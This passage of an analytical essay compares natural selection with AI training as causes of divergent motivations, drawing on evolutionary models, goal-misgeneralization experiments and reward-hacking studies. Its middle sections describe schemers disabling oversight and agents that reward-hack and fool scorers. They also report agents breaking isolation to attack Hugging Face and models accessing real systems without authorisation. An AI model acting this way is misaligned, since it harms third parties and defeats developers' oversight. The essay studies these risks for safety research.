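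The two continued in a dialogue called *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, where Cannell conceded that individuals vary greatly in how well their wants match their own fitness and claimed success only for the species as a whole. TekhneMakre answered that the population grew as a side effect. In his view, people develop technology for their own reasons, technology gives them power, and for a time that power also produces more people. What they do once they no longer need the extra people is better evidence of what they want. TekhneMakre gave up the phrase "misaligned with evolution" because evolution does not plan ahead and has no goals for anyone to depart from.

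Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* goes further than Cannell by defining natural selection broadly, as favouring whatever tends to exist, including rocks and ideas as well as genes. She thinks humans have a fair chance of lasting a very long time and perhaps of spreading to other galaxies, although she sees a large risk that they will destroy themselves. She finds it surprising that human urges have brought people this far, since urges that worked in 200,000 BC might have been useless by 2023.

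One reply is that Grace's reading revives group selection, the idea that traits spread because they benefit the whole group, even though a trait can become more common within a group while driving that group extinct. Another is that survival helps with almost any goal. Creatures that wanted art, status, or knowledge would all have reason to stay alive and gather resources, so human survival is weak evidence that people want what selection rewarded. Applied to AI, Grace's reading supports the prediction that AI systems will be good at persisting, but not that they will do what their developers want.

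I think Cannell's figures bear on the conclusion about severity, though not on whether motivations diverged. Humans show that minds can want things other than what the process that shaped them rewarded, and still produce a great deal of what it rewarded, at least for a time. Byrnes agrees that people today are far from failing catastrophically to spread their genes, but adds that this could change. If people one day moved their minds into computers, the number of DNA molecules could fall to zero, and nothing in the history of evolution determines whether digital copies of the genes should count instead.

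### Four pathways to divergence

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness. An adaptation is a mechanism that spread because it increased ancestors' fitness, and it works the same way whether or not it still does. On this view, it is unsurprising that modern humans have fewer descendants than they could. The view leaves open why the mechanisms took the form they did. There are four possible explanations: ancestors had no concept of fitness, selection gave them desires for proxies of fitness, the environment changed, and culture changed what people pursue.

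Yudkowsky argues that early humans had no concept of fitness. Cannell replies that they had ideas close to it. A Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted something close to fitness, and "be fruitful and multiply" is an old instruction. The missing concept can therefore explain why nobody wanted exactly fitness, but not why people who understand what a large family is would want a small one.

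Even if people had had the concept of fitness early on, they might still have ended up wanting proxies for it. The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson have studied why natural selection would give creatures preferences, and which ones. In this theory, evolution supplies the preferences and individuals learn how to satisfy them. A creature that understood how its actions affect its reproduction would do best to want fitness directly, but one that often gets this wrong can do better by wanting intermediate things such as food. Suppose that a sweet tooth leads an animal to the more useful food nine times in ten, while a desire for fitness, guided by the animal's own reasoning, does so seven times in ten. The sweet tooth would spread, even though the other animal wants exactly what selection rewards. If the animals reasoned better, the desire for fitness could spread instead.

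**Desires for proxies.** Goodman and her colleagues describe the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's theory that people evolved to strive for wealth and status and to balance family size against them. Until recently, wealth and status closely predicted whether a person's children would survive and reproduce. Now nearly all children survive, few people are too poor to have any, and modern labour markets offer far more scope for competition. If people had wanted only surviving descendants, they would have used the new wealth to raise larger families, and the puzzle Vining reported would not have arisen. People without desires for proxies could still make mistakes when their environment changed, but they would correct them once they noticed.

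If the environment had stayed the same, people's wants would have reduced their number of descendants only slightly. *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia* compares families before and after Mongolia privatised its economy. Among women past childbearing age, wealthier women had higher reproductive success in every region, but after privatisation the modern pattern of wealthier people having fewer children began to appear.

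Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui use a simple economic model that shows how this can happen without any change in what people want:

$$U = u(Y) + aN, \qquad Y = (1 - bN)W$$

A person chooses the number of children, N, that gives the most satisfaction, U, from children and income together. The person's desire for each child is a, the share of working time each child takes up is b, the wage is W, and the income left over is Y. A higher wage makes children easier to afford, but the time spent on them costs more in lost earnings. In an invented example, the satisfaction from income is u(Y) = 2√Y, each child takes a tenth of the person's time, and a is about 0.14. The best choice is then five children at a wage of 1 and two at a wage of 1.6, even though the desire for children, a, is the same in both cases.

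In this calculation, contraception is only a means of choosing N, and people had cruder means before it, such as infanticide. The pill therefore looks less decisive than in the usual account, and the price of parents' time looks more so. Wages don't explain everything either. In the British data, years of education accounted for about a quarter of the typical link between a polygenic score and family size. People also dispute whether the environment is new in the relevant sense. Quintin Pope compares people who grow up with contraception to a fresh training run, because they learn their values in its presence.

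In Kaplan's theory, people strive for whatever their culture recognises as wealth and status, so culture can redirect an evolved desire without altering it. Culture can push people towards fitness as well as away from it. Some religious communities, for example, encourage large families. A comment on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* proposes that cultural values were themselves useful proxies at first, adopted by tribes because they helped in competition with other tribes.

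It is hard to say how humans without culture would behave, because so much else would disappear with it. They would have no contraceptive pill, and no schools or careers to take time from raising children. They would also have no farming or medicine, so their population would probably have stayed closer to that of the other great apes. Removing culture would therefore remove both much of the modern shortfall in descendants and the vast population that Cannell counts as evolution's success.

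## Which motivations does AI training select, and what has been observed?

The inheritance mark points at motivations, so the AI half of the diagram needs its own evidence and its own account of how training favours some motivations over others. Redwood Research's behavioral selection model gives such an account as a causal graph.

### How a motivation gains influence

In this model, a trained network is a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence its behaviour. Motivations and simple reflexes are both examples. Training changes how much influence each pattern has.

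The main example is a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. In each episode the agent writes a program, and its reward is the number of test cases the program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate the work. In the graph, arrows run from the agent's actions to the tests and to the reward model's score, and from both of these to the reward. The reward affects whether the pattern behind those actions has influence in deployment, when people use the finished system. More arrows run from that influence to anything a deployed system can bring about, such as gaining resources for some long-term goal.

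We can predict how well a motivation will do by working out which actions it favours, then following the arrows to see how far those actions help it keep its influence. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can raise that number only by passing more tests, the real reward rises too, and the motivation gains influence. If the agent learns to edit the log file, the number rises but the reward doesn't, so the motivation gains no influence. The same motivation can therefore do well in a weak agent and badly in a more capable one.

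### Three kinds of motivation that earn the same reward

In Redwood's model, three kinds of motivation are as fit as possible, meaning they lead to the behaviour that training rewards most.

Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something just before selection in the graph, such as reward. A coding agent of this kind would write good programs when that earned the most reward and cheat when cheating earned more. The human counterpart is someone who wants as many descendants as possible. Men who go to great lengths to father children through sperm donation come close. The rarity of such people is weak evidence about AI systems, because early humans had no concept of fitness, whereas a language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about reward and training before reinforcement learning begins.

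Schemers have goals that being selected would help them achieve. An agent with almost any long-term goal could perform well in training so that it reaches deployment with its goal intact and can pursue it there. Scheming of this kind has almost no counterpart in human evolution. A king might want many heirs so that his dynasty can finish a cathedral, but his children don't inherit that wish through his genes, so having more of them does little to spread it. An AI's weights, however, could carry such a plan from training into deployment.

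The model's third category is the kludge, a mixture of narrow drives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour. A coding agent might have one drive to make tests pass, even by writing the expected answers into the program, and another to tell users what they like to hear. This is the category that resembles humans. According to Redwood's follow-up to the model, people vary in such drives. Those who care more about status pursue titles, public recognition and social media followings, while very curious people more often become researchers. These drives all helped some of our ancestors, but they now lead to very different lives.

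All three kinds lead to the same behaviour in training, so the reward cannot distinguish between them, but they lead to different behaviour in deployment. A schemer might disable the systems people use to oversee it, or interfere with the training of later models. A competent reward-seeker might find ways to get reward that its developers had never considered. A kludge would probably keep flattering users and gaming tests, and would be less likely to carry out an elaborate plan unlike anything in its training.

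Something other than reward must decide between these motivations, such as which patterns the network had before reinforcement learning and which are easy to learn. Many long-term goals could motivate scheming, so a simple count of possible motivations favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time why good performance serves its goal, which counts against it compared with a kludge of ready-made habits that needs no such reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues left the same problem open.

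### Why intended motivations can lose

Developers usually want an agent that tries to write correct code and report honestly on it, rather than any of these three. Redwood's model implies that when the reward is flawed, such an agent is less fit than one that exploits the flaw.

Imagine a task with ten tests, one of which is faulty and rejects correct code. An agent with the intended motivation passes nine tests and gets 6 points from the reward model, for a reward of 15. A reward-seeking agent adds a special case to satisfy the faulty test and describes its work in more flattering terms, so it gets 10 + 8 = 18. Suppose also that the intended motivation starts with 90 per cent of the influence on behaviour and that every round of training multiplies each motivation's influence in proportion to its reward. After n rounds, the ratio between the two is:

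$$\frac{w_{\text{intended}}}{w_{\text{reward}}} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\left(\frac{15}{18}\right)^n$$

They are about equal after 12 rounds, and after 30 the intended motivation has less than 4 per cent of the influence. This multiplication rule is a simplification and is closer to evolution strategies, which score randomly altered copies of a network, than to gradient descent. It also assumes that the agent discovers the special case during training. If it never does, the flaw does not put the intended motivation at a disadvantage. Repairing the test and the reward model would also remove the disadvantage, but the intended motivation would then only tie with the others.

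The intended motivation has no counterpart in human evolution, because evolution has no intentions. Human evolution has one gap, between the selection criterion and what people want. AI development adds a second, between what developers want and what they reward. A reward-seeker that games a faulty test is misaligned, because it does something its developers never wanted, but it has not diverged from the criterion. It is more like a person who devotes his life to spreading his genes than one who uses contraception. The analogy with human evolution therefore helps explain cases where an AI system scores badly because it wants something else, but is much less useful for cases where it scores well by cheating.

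### What the follow-up corrects

The follow-up still describes the model as useful for the short and medium term, but says it leaves out important causes of AI motivations. The most serious omission is reflection, in which an agent thinks about its own motives and may decide to drop some or weigh them differently. The follow-up acknowledges that this could matter more than everything in the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same process in their case for severity.

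Culture is also missing. Selection in the ancestral environment leaves much of human motivation unexplained, and the follow-up attributes a large part of it to cultural evolution. Its author expects something similar in AI systems once they can stay coherent for long enough, particularly if they gain better memory, can communicate with one another and have some control over their own learning. At the time of writing, the author judged that they still tended to become incoherent in very long contexts as errors accumulated.

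Both omissions mainly concern later learning, a variable in the selection diagram that the table left unmarked. Leaving it unmarked is reasonable for a system that starts each conversation afresh, but harder to defend for one that learns for months after training ends.

The follow-up also says that people often conflate reward hacking, which is scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the developers intended, with the motivation behind it. Any of the three kinds of motivation would lead an agent to hack when hacking increases the measured reward. We can therefore infer from hacking that the reward was wrong, but little about what the agent wants.

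### A wrong goal under a correct reward

To find a wrong motivation, researchers need a case in which the reward was right and the system still pursued something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced the first experimental examples in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

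A failure like this is goal misgeneralization, which differs from plain incompetence. To make the difference exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's recorded behaviour, τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it follows a policy with no goal at all. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average,

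$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where the left side is the probability of that behaviour averaged over possible goals, and the right side is its probability averaged over goalless policies. In a small grid world, where they could calculate both, an agent that went reliably to the goal's old position had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed. One that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of about 7 per cent. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun the researchers had to infer the goal from further experiments.

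One of these experiments used an end wall that the agent could pass through. The training method has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. But the actor went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, so the two parts had learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

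Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin. This resembles Yudkowsky's account of early humans, in which they had no concept of fitness. The missing representation also made the agent hard to help. Letting it ask a supervisor for advice improved its results, but methods that used its internal state to decide when to ask triggered requests only after it had made mistakes.

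Langosco and colleagues compare another game in the 2021 experiments to the human pursuit of wealth and status. Agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys led to more reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues add that an agent with little experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward if it trains on a proxy, as in the example of the sweet tooth.

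CoinRun also shows that some divergence can be easy to remove. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents pursued the coin far more reliably. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then reached coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent went for the coin after it continued learning in the new levels, though it received no reward information there. Our ancestors had no equivalent of these extra levels, since none of them grew up with modern contraception. But the experimenters knew which proxy to separate from the intended goal. Developers who don't know which proxies a system has learned can only vary the training and hope that this separates those proxies from the goal.

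These results show a wrong goal in the behavioural sense, but it is less certain that they show a wrong motivation. A network could move right out of habit, without anticipating the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The CoinRun results therefore show that training on a correct reward can produce competent behaviour aimed at something else, but they are weaker evidence about systems that plan.

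### When reward hacking spreads

A language model that learns to hack its reward may also begin to misbehave in ways that the reward never encouraged, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites several studies of it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found it in models that had learned reward hacking during the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for real products. *School of Reward Hacks* reports that models trained to hack harmless tasks went on to misbehave more broadly.

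The hacking in such experiments shows only that the reward was wrong, since the model did what earned points. The spread from hacking to unrelated harm is better evidence that the model's motivations changed. Training did not reward the unrelated harm, so something more general than a habit of gaming tests must have gained influence over the model's behavior. That could be a willingness to break rules, or the model's view of itself as the kind of system that breaks them.

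MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that a model can learn to hack with much less misbehaviour elsewhere if the training instructions describe hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Presumably the model is then practising obedience rather than cheating. The same reward for the same act can therefore produce different motivations in AI training, which makes motivations harder to predict from the reward alone. Natural selection has no counterpart to such a prompt, because nothing in it tells an organism why a behaviour is being rewarded.

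*Conditional misalignment* reports that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it, so the bad behaviour returns in contexts that trigger it. A model might learn to misbehave only when its instructions resemble those in training, and would then look well behaved in ordinary tests. So if a model trained with inoculation prompting behaves well without the special prompt, that is not enough to show that it has the motivations developers wanted.

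### Agents that studied the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

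Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to pass honestly because of a mistake in the test, and they looked for a general way to make the scorer pass them anyway. They also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer improperly. OpenAI had not included that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they already had.

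This is partly a case of wrong reward, since the scorer would have accepted improper answers and some tasks rewarded only those. But the agents' mistake is better evidence about their motivation than a successful hack would have been. They kept working because of a false belief about what would earn a pass. That is planning towards a result, which nobody has shown in CoinRun. An evaluation score doesn't ordinarily change an agent's weights, so if these agents wanted it anyway, the score was a proxy, like sweetness without calories.

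It is harder to say which of Redwood's three kinds these agents belonged to. An agent that wanted only its own high score would not normally risk failing its task to gather information for others, but some of these agents did. Several believed they could no longer get a valid pass, so they had little to lose, and METR also describes a general inclination to help their peers. This looks more like a kludge than pure reward-seeking. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering their transcripts always wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human readers, which is some evidence against scheming.

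This reading is limited because the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and because an agent's written reasoning may leave out part of what drives its behaviour. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so it is still an inference that past rewards led to an interest in scorers.

### What developers find in their own models

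Most of what current systems do is closer to what their developers intended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In standard tests of harmlessness, user wellbeing and bias, the model did about as well as its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, and it rarely refused harmless requests. On security tasks, however, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This may reflect excessive compliance more than a hidden aim.

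Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. This false belief explains some of what they did, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes their behaviour to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness sounds like a drive that training on tasks would strengthen.

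Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed possible internet access, and found no further case as severe. The search looked for only one kind of event, so it does not measure how common misaligned motivations are in general. Claude may also share the blind spots of the models it reviewed, since they belong to the same family.

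A low risk rating does not mean that a model wants what its developers want. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on which the Opus 5.5 rating relies, argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about would do little expected harm, that models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. A model with some wrong motivations could still pose a low risk on these grounds. The report lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

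According to the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic also kept the rating at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2, although that model was better at acting covertly and this weakened some of the supporting claims. Anthropic judged that the other evidence was strong enough to support the conclusion without those claims.

Reward hacking varies far more between developers than these ratings suggest. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports how leading models did in 25 scenarios run by the AI security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward 0.8 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 4.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.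 All of these companies train large networks by gradient descent, so gradient descent alone can't explain a high rate of reward hacking. Much of the difference must come from the rewards, the training data and each developer's other choices.

The evolution argument predicts good behaviour in circumstances like those of training, so good behaviour there is only weak evidence against it. Ordinary evaluations often resemble training in this way. Good behaviour in unfamiliar circumstances that offer new ways to obtain a proxy is stronger evidence that divergence is not the usual result, and people now constantly put AI systems in such circumstances. Anyone who expects divergence to be common has to explain why most of that use goes as intended, since the incidents of 2026 account for only a small part of it.

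## Do natural selection and gradient descent apply the same pressure?

Natural selection and gradient descent both favour whatever improves a score now, regardless of later effects. The pressure mark is there because they may differ in how they turn a given advantage into a change in the genome or the weights.

### Two equations for one step

Quantitative geneticists predict a population's response to selection with the multivariate breeder's equation, shown on the left. The basic step of gradient descent, on the right, has a similar shape:

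$$\Delta\bar{z} = G\beta, \qquad \Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla L$$

In the breeder's equation, z̄ lists the population's average value for each trait, and Δz̄ is the change in those averages over one generation. β lists the strength of selection on each trait, meaning how much relative reproductive success rises with one more unit of that trait while the others stay the same. G is a matrix whose diagonal entries give the heritable variance of each trait, and whose other entries measure how much pairs of traits vary together because the same genes affect both.

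In the gradient step, θ is the list of weights, L is the loss, and ∇L gives how fast the loss rises with each weight. The minus sign points the step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η scales its length. Under standard assumptions, β is the gradient of the logarithm of average fitness, so both processes follow a gradient. But selection multiplies its gradient by a matrix of variation rather than by a single number, as gradient descent does.

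Suppose that people vary in how much they like sweet food and in how much they want descendants. Selection favours both traits equally, with a strength of 0.1, but the heritable variance is 1 for the sweet tooth and only 0.01 for the desire for descendants. If no genes affect both traits, one generation of selection gives:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\ 0.1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.1\\ 0.001\end{pmatrix}$$

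Natural selection takes 100 generations to move the desire for descendants as far as it moves the sweet tooth in one. If each trait were instead a single weight in a network, with the same slope of 0.1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 would move both by 0.1 in one step.

A lack of variation could explain part of the human case. If hardly anyone in the ancestral population differed in how much they wanted descendants as such, selection could hardly have strengthened that desire, however useful it would have been. Gradient descent doesn't need a population that already varies, because it can strengthen any weight when doing so would reduce the loss.

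But motivations are not single weights. They depend on many weights at once, and some respond to a change in the weights much more than others. Write z for a network's traits and J for the matrix of how much each trait changes with each weight. A small gradient step then changes the traits by:

$$\Delta z = -\eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla_z L$$

This is the breeder's equation again, with JJᵀ in place of G. If the desire for descendants changes by 0.1 for each unit of its weight, the slope along that weight is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The weight therefore moves by 0.01, and the desire moves by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, the same as in the population. If the network has no rudiment of a motivation, small changes in the weights may not affect that motivation at all.

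So gradient descent makes divergence less likely only if the network already has some version of the intended motivation that training can easily strengthen. A language model trained on human writing is more likely to have one than an early human was. Even then, the gradient step that strengthens this motivation also strengthens any proxy that reduces the loss equally well.

In both processes, pressure on one trait can also change another. Suppose that some genes raise both the sweet tooth and the desire for descendants, so that the off-diagonal entries of G are 0.05, and that selection favours the sweet tooth with a strength of 0.1 and opposes the desire with the same strength. If the desire's own variance is 0.01, it changes by 0.05 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.004, so it rises although selection opposes it. In a network, training one trait can likewise change others that depend on the same weights.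 This may be why misbehaviour spreads from reward hacking to unrelated tasks. Because the effect occurs in both processes, it gives no reason to expect more divergence from one than from the other.

### When the two coincide

In a simple enough setting, mutation and selection follow the gradient on average. Oly Sourbut proves this for a parent with two offspring, one of which becomes the next parent. The genome is a list of continuous numbers, mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and the fitter offspring is more likely to be chosen. If fitness rises towards the east and is level from north to south, a mutation to the east might be chosen 51 times in 100, one to the west 49 times, and one to the north or south 50 times. Over many generations, the steps north and south cancel out and a small drift to the east remains.

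Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, derive a similar result for neural networks and give the learning rate. Their procedure uses a single network. At each step it adds an independent random number to every weight, with mean 0 and variance σ². It always keeps the change if the loss falls or stays level. If the loss rises by ΔL, it keeps the change with probability e^(−λΔL), where a larger λ makes it stricter. For small mutations, the weights then follow

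$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla L + \text{noise}$$

This is gradient descent with a learning rate of λσ²/2, plus random jitter that averages out over many separate runs. If the procedure accepts only changes that do not increase the loss, the average step still points down the slope, but its size no longer grows with the steepness. Whitelam and colleagues also found in simulations that the match can hold for mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

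A single run can look very different from the average. With σ = 0.01 and λ = 100, the learning rate is 0.005. For a weight with a slope of 0.1, the average movement is 0.0005 per step, while the random movement is typically 0.01, twenty times as large. Random movements partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, and the total average movement catches up after about 400 steps. Evolution and a mutated network may therefore wander a long way before a weak pressure has a noticeable effect. The wandering has no preferred direction, so it doesn't favour proxies over the criterion.

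### How much the equivalence leaves out

Sourbut accepts that real natural selection does not fully meet his conditions. His first proof assumes a fixed fitness function, a population of one or two, and no exchange of genes. To cover larger populations, he assumes either that no new mutation appears until the last one has spread to everyone or died out, or that genes mix so thoroughly that the population never splits.

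The second assumption excludes speciation by definition. Critics of the proof argue that a population spread over the loss landscape of a large network would split quickly, particularly near saddle points. A saddle point is like a mountain pass, level at the top but falling away on two sides. A single network just to the left of the pass will roll left, but if a population straddles it, some members will roll each way. Further passes will divide the population again, until it resembles many separate runs of gradient descent. Training normally produces just one of those runs, which affects how varied the results are, but there is no evident reason why a single run should be more likely to end in a proxy.

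Real mutations are also discrete. A mutation can replace one letter of DNA with another, but it can't change a letter by a thousandth. Such a jump can cross a small dip in fitness that would trap a process that follows the slope, and whether it does depends on the landscape's curvature as well as its slope. But gradient descent with a large learning rate also jumps, and a jump can land on a proxy as easily as on the intended motivation.

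Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in their noise. In AI training, the noise comes mostly from which examples happen to be in each batch. If every example that raises one weight also raises another, this noise will move the two weights together, whereas independent mutations would move them separately. The training data therefore influence even the random changes, which can help or hurt depending on what the data contain.

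A more general objection is that the equivalence proves very little. A process that has no built-in bias toward any direction and responds only to the local slope must, on average, step along that slope, because nothing else singles out a direction. By that standard, almost every method that tries small changes and keeps the good ones counts as gradient descent, including methods that perform so differently that engineers have reason to choose between them. Sourbut replies that such details matter for some purposes but probably not for the usual conclusion that selecting systems that achieve something need not produce systems that want it.

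That conclusion is that divergence is possible, which was never in much doubt. The equivalence gives less support to the claim that divergence is the usual result. When two motivations earn the same reward, as in the maze with red doors, the outcome depends on how easily each one forms, which the proofs do not address.

### When every copy faces the same luck

Natural selection and gradient descent differ more substantially when the environment is uncertain and all individuals face the same outcome. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) consider copies of an AI agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might send a requested document or withhold it. The environment rewards sending in 80 per cent of generations and withholding in the other 20 per cent. The rewarded action is the same for every copy in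 a generation, and the copies must choose before they know which it is. Each copy that chooses correctly leaves m copies in the next generation, and the rest leave none.

If a share f of the copies sends the document, the lineage multiplies by mf in a generation that rewards sending and by m(1 − f) in one that rewards withholding. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

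$$g(f) = \ln m + 0.8\ln f + 0.2\ln(1-f)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), so f = 0.8. The lineage grows fastest when its split matches the frequency of the rewards. Each copy then earns the reward with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, although a copy that always sent the document would earn it 80 per cent of the time. With m = 2, the figures for several splits are:

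| Share of copies that send | Chance that a copy earns the reward | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 95% | 77% | × 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | × 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | Extinct at the first generation that rewards withholding |

A lineage with a 95/5 split still grows, but after 100 generations it will typically be less than a millionth the size of one with an 80/20 split. A lineage that always sends the document lasts five generations on average. Biologists call this kind of splitting bet-hedging, and it follows the same logic as an investor who spreads money over several assets because one bad year could wipe out any one of them.

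Gradient ascent on expected reward has no such reason to hedge. The expected reward is

$$J(f) = 0.8f + 0.2(1-f) = 0.2 + 0.6f$$

and its slope is 0.6 whatever the value of f. Starting from an even split with a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.06. Five steps bring the system to 80/20, where the slope is as steep as before, and by the ninth step it has reached the limit of 100/0. An expected reward of 0.8 is the best available, and averaging has removed the risk that matters to a lineage.

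The contrast depends on what the process rewards as well as on how it makes changes. Language models first learn to predict text, and the usual loss for prediction penalises the logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. If one word follows a phrase 80 per cent of the time and another follows it 20 per cent of the time, the average loss is

$$L(f) = -0.8\ln f - 0.2\ln(1-f)$$

where f is the probability the model gives to the more common word. Apart from the constant ln m, this is the growth rate with its sign reversed, so gradient descent on it stops at 80/20. The move to 100/0 comes from maximising expected reward, as reinforcement learning does.

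Selection also stops favoring hedging when the copies don't share the same luck. If each copy faced its own independent draw, good and bad luck would balance out within every generation. The lineage would then multiply by m(0.2 + 0.6f), and always sending would be best. Brennan and colleagues find that the best share is 0.88 when the copies face a common draw in half of the generations. They also assume that a wrong choice leaves no copies, and the best split can change if it leaves a few.

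Individuals who hedge pass up a better chance of reproducing, but they do what makes their lineage grow, just as a network at 100/0 does what maximises its expected reward. Neither behaviour is divergence, because each is what the process's criterion favours. The difference between the processes therefore makes divergence neither more nor less likely, but it does affect how failures are distributed. In a population that hedges, some members will usually do the right thing. If developers run many copies of a network at 100/0, all of them will send the document on the occasions when they should have withheld it. This applies only where the agent can't tell those occasions from the rest. If some requests are visibly improper, training can teach the network to refuse them and grant the others.

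AI agents face selection as well as gradient descent. Brennan and colleagues point out that a customer gives the next job to the instance that finished the last one, and that a platform may cut off an instance that breaks a rule. In a test environment that rewards only finishing the task, selection favours 100/0 too. They suggest interpreting the attack on Hugging Face this way, because the agents had a single measure of success, but caution that one cannot tell from the incident how the agents acquired their behaviour.

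### Tuning language models by mutation

Researchers can now compare the two kinds of pressure on the same language model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tuned models with several billion weights by an evolution strategy, a method that never computes a gradient directly. In each round they made 30 copies of the model, added a little random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies' answers. They then updated the original by the rule:

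$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

N is the number of copies, εₙ is the random direction in which copy n differs from the original, Rₙ is its score relative to the other copies, and α is the learning rate. The model moves towards the changes that did well and away from those that did badly. The method combines all 30 copies into one new model, so no copy survives as it would in nature. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies for much smaller networks, so it was surprising that 30 were enough.

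The comparison was with reinforcement learning, mainly GRPO, a method that has the model write several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. On an arithmetic puzzle, the evolution strategy raised the accuracy of a model with seven billion weights from 31.2 per cent to 66.8 per cent, while the best reinforcement learning result was 57.5 per cent. Some of the differences in this experiment are due as much to the software as to the type of pressure. On the smallest model, one implementation of GRPO scored no more than 0.5 per cent and another scored 13.0 per cent, close to the evolution strategy's 14.4 per cent.

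The test most relevant to reward hacking rewarded a model for short answers. Each question had a shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour, and the reward depended only on how close the model's answer came to that length. Any three characters would have scored as well as "Red". Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, until Qiu and colleagues added a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. They report no such hacking with the evolution strategy, which had no penalty. At similar rewards, its answers also stayed about twice as close to the original model's as GRPO's did, by their measure, and its results varied much less between runs.

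They offer two explanations. GRPO explores by choosing each piece of text partly at random, so it has many chances to stumble on a symbol that pays. The evolution strategy varies the weights instead and has each copy give its most likely answer. It also scores a whole neighbourhood of weights, so that what it improves is roughly

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

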